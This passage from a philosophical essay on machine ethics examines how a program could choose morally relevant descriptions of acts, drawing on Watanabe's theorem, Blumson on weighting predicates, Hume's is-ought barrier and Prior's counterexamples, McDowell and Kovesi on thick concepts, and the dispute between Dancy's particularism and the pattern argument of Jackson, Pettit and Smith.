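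A predicate true of both A and B must include those two types but may include or exclude C and D, which leaves 2² = 4 predicates. Any other pair also shares four predicates, including a lie on a Tuesday and an honest statement on another day.

| True of A and B (two lies) | True of A and D (a lie and an honest statement) |
|---|---|
| is a lie | is a lie on a Tuesday or honest on another day |
| is a lie or made on a Tuesday | is honest or made on a Tuesday |
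| is a lie or made on another day | is a lie or made on another day |
| is a statement | is a statement |

Any two types share four predicates. Four more are true only of the first type, four only of the second, and four of neither. If we measure similarity as the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the two types, every pair scores 4/12, or 1/3. Recording more features does not make any pair more similar than another, because with n types, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates.

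Whether a property seems artificial can depend on which words a language treats as basic. The property "is a lie on a Tuesday or honest on another day" seems artificial to us, but suppose a language had a single word for it, "flim". Speakers whose basic words were "lie" and "flim" could define "made on a Tuesday" as "either a lie that is flim or an honest statement that is not", and the day of the week would seem artificial to them. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups his theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

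Blumson considers several ways of counting fewer predicates as properties. If we exclude only the predicates that nothing satisfies, every pair still scores 1/3. If we keep only the most specific predicates, one for each type, no two types share a property and every pair scores 0. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with just one property, so different things again score 0.

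Blumson instead keeps all the predicates and weights them by how natural or important they are. In a crude example, "is a lie" and "is honest" each have a weight of 3, the two predicates about days each have a weight of 1, and the other twelve each have a weight of 0. Two lies on different days then share a weight of 3 and differ by 1 + 1, so their similarity is 3/5. A lie and an honest statement on the same Tuesday share a weight of 1 and differ by 3 + 3, so their similarity is 1/7. If we swap the weights of 3 and 1, the two results also swap.

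The theorem does not require these weights to be moral. Goodman pointed out that a pilot compares luggage by weight, whereas passengers compare it by destination and owner. A programmer could weight the features of an act by how much they help the agent succeed. John Doe's lie would then count for a lot because it gets him the loan, and the mole on his shoulder would count for nothing. The solutions of O'Neill and of Hooker and Kim suggest a psychological weighting, in which a feature counts if the agent would have acted differently without it.

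But the programmer also has to show that these weights are the right ones for moral assessment. Someone who gives weight to John Doe's sister's operation, which plays no part in how the lie works, has made no mistake about causes. To reject this person's weights, the programmer needs a view about what matters morally, although the same view might then apply to every case.

Logic alone does little to determine the weights. Blumson argues that a conjunction should weigh at least as much as either of its parts. "A lie told on a Tuesday" would then weigh at least as much as "a lie", so this constraint does not help remove irrelevant details from a tailored maxim.

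Demanding consistency does not help either. In *A Teleological Challenge for Relevant Similarity*, Kvernenes considers the common requirement in legal reasoning that a feature cited as a similarity be present in every case a court treats alike and absent from the rest. Suppose each of four cases has a feature the others lack, F₁ to F₄. A lawyer who wants to group the first case with the fourth can satisfy the requirement by citing the feature "F₁ or F₄". Any other grouping can be justified in the same way, much as a condition that fits only one person makes universalization trivial.

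This is also a problem for programs that learn from ethicists' verdicts, such as GenEth. The rule "F₁ or F₄" fits all the known verdicts, but it would class every new case as unlike the first and fourth, even one that closely resembles them. A learning program must therefore favor some features over others before it can learn anything useful from examples.

### From "is" to "ought"

If some weighting is needed, a principle usually credited to David Hume appears to rule out deriving the right one from facts alone. In the version that Vranas (2010) discusses in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative sentence. "We should assess this act as a lie" looks like a normative sentence, and if it is one, no collection of facts about John Doe entails it.

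The logician Arthur Prior, who also devised the Good Samaritan puzzle, published counterexamples to this principle in 1960. Let D be "John Doe lied" and N be "John Doe ought to repay the money". D entails "D or N", and we can ask whether "D or N" is normative:

- If it is, a descriptive sentence, D, entails a normative one.
- If it is not, then "D or N" and "not D" are both descriptive. Together they entail N, which is normative.

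The principle fails either way, but nobody could use this trick to discover what John Doe ought to do. Anyone who accepts "D or N" only because Doe lied cannot then assume that he did not lie.

Another of Prior's examples is more relevant to choosing descriptions. If undertakers are church officers, it follows that undertakers ought to do whatever all church officers ought to do. The closure rule similarly extends a prohibition on killing Jan to destroying her cells, once a user has entered the connection between the two. A fact is then enough to extend a prohibition from one description to another, but the original prohibition must have another source.

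Logicians have since proved versions of Hume's principle that survive Prior's examples. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, compare it with other limits on inference, such as the principle that facts about particular things never entail a claim about everything. In outline, the proof for norms is as follows:

1. Call a sentence descriptive if, once true, it stays true however we change the norms while leaving all the other facts alone.
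2. Call a sentence normative if, whenever it is true, some change in the norms would make it false.
3. Take any descriptive premises that can be true together, and imagine a situation in which they are.
4. If a normative conclusion is false in that situation, the premises do not entail it.
5. If it is true, change the norms to make it false. The premises are still true, so they do not entail it.

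On these definitions, "D or N" is neither descriptive nor normative. If John Doe lied, it stays true however the norms change, but if he did not lie and ought to repay the money, a change in the norms can make it false. Prior's dilemma depended on classifying every sentence as one or the other.

Vranas objects that "A is necessary" still entails "A is obligatory". Standard deontic logic has this result because whatever is true in every possible world is true in the acceptable ones. Such obligations are trivial, since nobody could violate them, and they do not help to choose a description. A more useful exception comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can", under which the bystander in a wheelchair has no duty to reach the drowning child. Later barrier theorems allow for exceptions of this kind. *Barriers to Entailment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Russell's book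 on the subject as a response to Prior and more.

None of these theorems prevents a system with one moral axiom from reaching specific moral conclusions, because its premises are no longer all descriptive. If whatever poisons people is forbidden, chemistry can tell us which substances we may not put in the soup. A system can choose descriptions in the same way:

1. We should assess an act under the description on which the agent acts.
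2. John Doe acts on the description "promising falsely in order to get money".
3. So we should assess his act under that description.

Line 1 is normative and line 2 is psychological. The barrier theorems imply that a programmer needs line 1 or something like it. Herman might replace it with a rule that maxims must mention any deception. Either general premise can cover any number of cases, so the theorems do not show that each new case needs a new moral judgment.

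The theorems also cannot be used to detect a moral judgment inside an ordinary predicate. If "Karli murdered Jan" contains no deontic operator, it counts as descriptive even if the user meant by "murdered" that the killing was wrong, because changing the norms does not change the predicate.

### Following a moral concept from outside

We could remove these hidden judgments if we could replace every morally loaded term with a neutral definition. John McDowell's argument about "chaste" is meant to show that this may be impossible. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell was opposing the view that such concepts consist of a description and a separate attitude, and that people could therefore master the description without sharing the attitude.

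McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might continue correctly to 1,000 and then write 1,004 and 1,008, believing that this is the same procedure. Everything the pupil wrote before fits both procedures. Applied to moral concepts, the argument is roughly this:

1. People apply a moral concept to new cases that differ from the old ones in countless ways.
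2. An outsider could predict these new uses only if the cases had something in common that people could recognize without the moral outlook behind the concept.
3. There may be no such common feature.
4. The outsider may therefore be unable to follow the concept, however many examples they have seen.

Philosophers call the claim that there is no such feature the shapelessness thesis. In *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967, Kovesi (2004) explains in detail why it seems true of "murder". A murderer can use a knife or poison, or push the victim off a cliff, and people keep inventing new methods. Kovesi calls these variable features the "matter" of murder. All these killings are murder because someone intentionally takes the life of an innocent person for personal gain or satisfaction, which Kovesi calls the "form" of murder. We recognize a new kind of murder by its form, without looking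 for a physical resemblance to earlier ones.

Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word covers may be linked by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Kovesi replies that this would connect everything to everything else. Football is like tennis because both use a ball, and tennis is like chess because two people play it. But by the same reasoning, bombarding a city with cannonballs is like football, and a duel is like chess. This is close to the problem in Watanabe's theorem, and Kovesi answers that we need to know why we group the cases together.

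Kovesi also shows that the same difficulty arises outside morality. Tables vary in shape, material and number of legs, and we cannot list every combination that would make something a table. We recognize a table because we know what people need tables for. Väyrynen similarly argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors that are not specific to evaluation can explain why moral concepts seem shapeless. If so, shapelessness would make moral terms hard to define, but it would not show that only someone who shares the values behind them can apply them.

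However, the purpose of a concept does matter. According to Kovesi, we formed the concept of murder because we need to discourage certain acts and blame people for them. Suppose a programmer uses Kovesi's account of the concept's form as a definition. Under that definition, a man who kills an innocent stranger for a political cause, expecting no gain or satisfaction, would not count as a murderer, although many people would call him one. To decide whether to widen the definition, the programmer has to ask whether the man's act deserves the same blame as the killings it already covers.

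The programmer could keep "kill" and leave out "murder", as in the revised version of Olson's proof. But Kovesi observes that without the word "murder", we would have to use "wrong" to separate some killings from others. A system with only "kill" would need other premises to separate them, and somebody would have to choose those premises.

An outsider might learn to make the separation without sharing the community's moral views. An anthropologist who understands why a religion's followers consider certain foods unclean can correctly classify a food the followers have never seen. McDowell's argument is more convincing as a claim that the outsider must understand the point of a concept than as a claim that they must accept it. A program could likewise apply a community's concept without endorsing it, but its descriptions would still reflect that community's evaluations.

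### Features that change their moral force

Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can count differently as a reason in different cases. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then learn that you stole it from a library, the fact that I borrowed it from you may be no reason at all to give it back. If Dancy is right, a programmer who tries to avoid words like "murder" by listing the plain facts that count for and against an act will end up with an unreliable list.

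Dancy's view is a form of moral particularism, which denies that moral thought depends on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* treats Aristotle as a possible forefather of the view because he said that moral generalizations hold only for the most part. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of particularism.

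But even if facts change their moral force, there may still be a rule for how they change. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone whose verdict on an act changes with each new piece of information:

- The act breaks a promise, so it seems wrong.
- Breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, so the act seems right.
- Many more people died because of the broken promise, so it seems wrong again.

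A single rule gives all three verdicts: choose whichever act results in the fewest deaths, and if the numbers are equal, keep your promises. The rule is too simple to be a good moral theory, but it shows that a verdict can reverse repeatedly under a fixed rule. It also determines what the description has to include, namely any promise and all the deaths. Dancy would have to show that no rule, however complicated, could account for all such reversals.

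### The pattern argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be such a rule, because people could not otherwise learn moral words. In outline:

1. We learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. We can then apply it to an unlimited number of new cases, and other people can understand what we mean.
3. We could not do this unless the cases had something in common that we had learned to recognize.
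4. Two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some descriptive way.
5. What the cases have in common is therefore a descriptive pattern, which someone could in principle state.

The fourth step alone would not be enough, because it allows us to describe all wrong acts by listing every possible one in full detail, and nobody could learn an endless list. The third step is meant to ensure that the pattern is simple enough for a finite learner.

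A particularist can accept that wrong acts have something in common but deny that we can state it in descriptive terms. Perhaps they are alike only in being wrong, or in being cruel or unjust, and we learn to recognize those features directly. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends this possibility and concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject the shapelessness thesis. Particularists who take this view still have to explain how our brains, which receive only physical signals such as sights and sounds, sort the cases as they do. The sorting must respond to some pattern in those signals, although the pattern may be too complicated to put into words.

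Trained language models give some support to the idea that the choice of description follows a pattern. A finite set of numbers determines how a model describes any case, so in that sense its choice follows a rule. But nobody can work out the rule by inspecting the numbers, and the rule reflects the moral judgments in the training texts.

Watanabe's theorem complicates the pattern argument, because any set of examples fits a huge number of patterns. Learners can agree about new cases only if they give similar weight to the same features. They may share these weights because they have similar bodies and needs, or because someone has taught them what to notice, as in Herman's account. A programmer who wants to reproduce a moral concept therefore needs the learners' weights as well as their examples.

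Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a programmer may be unable to find the pattern without using moral judgments. To discover what cruel acts have in common, the programmer needs a sample of acts that people call cruel. The rule might mention only pain, intention and consent, but the programmer would have chosen those terms because they reproduced the verdicts in the sample. If two communities disagree about which acts are cruel, the programmer will find two patterns and have to choose between them.
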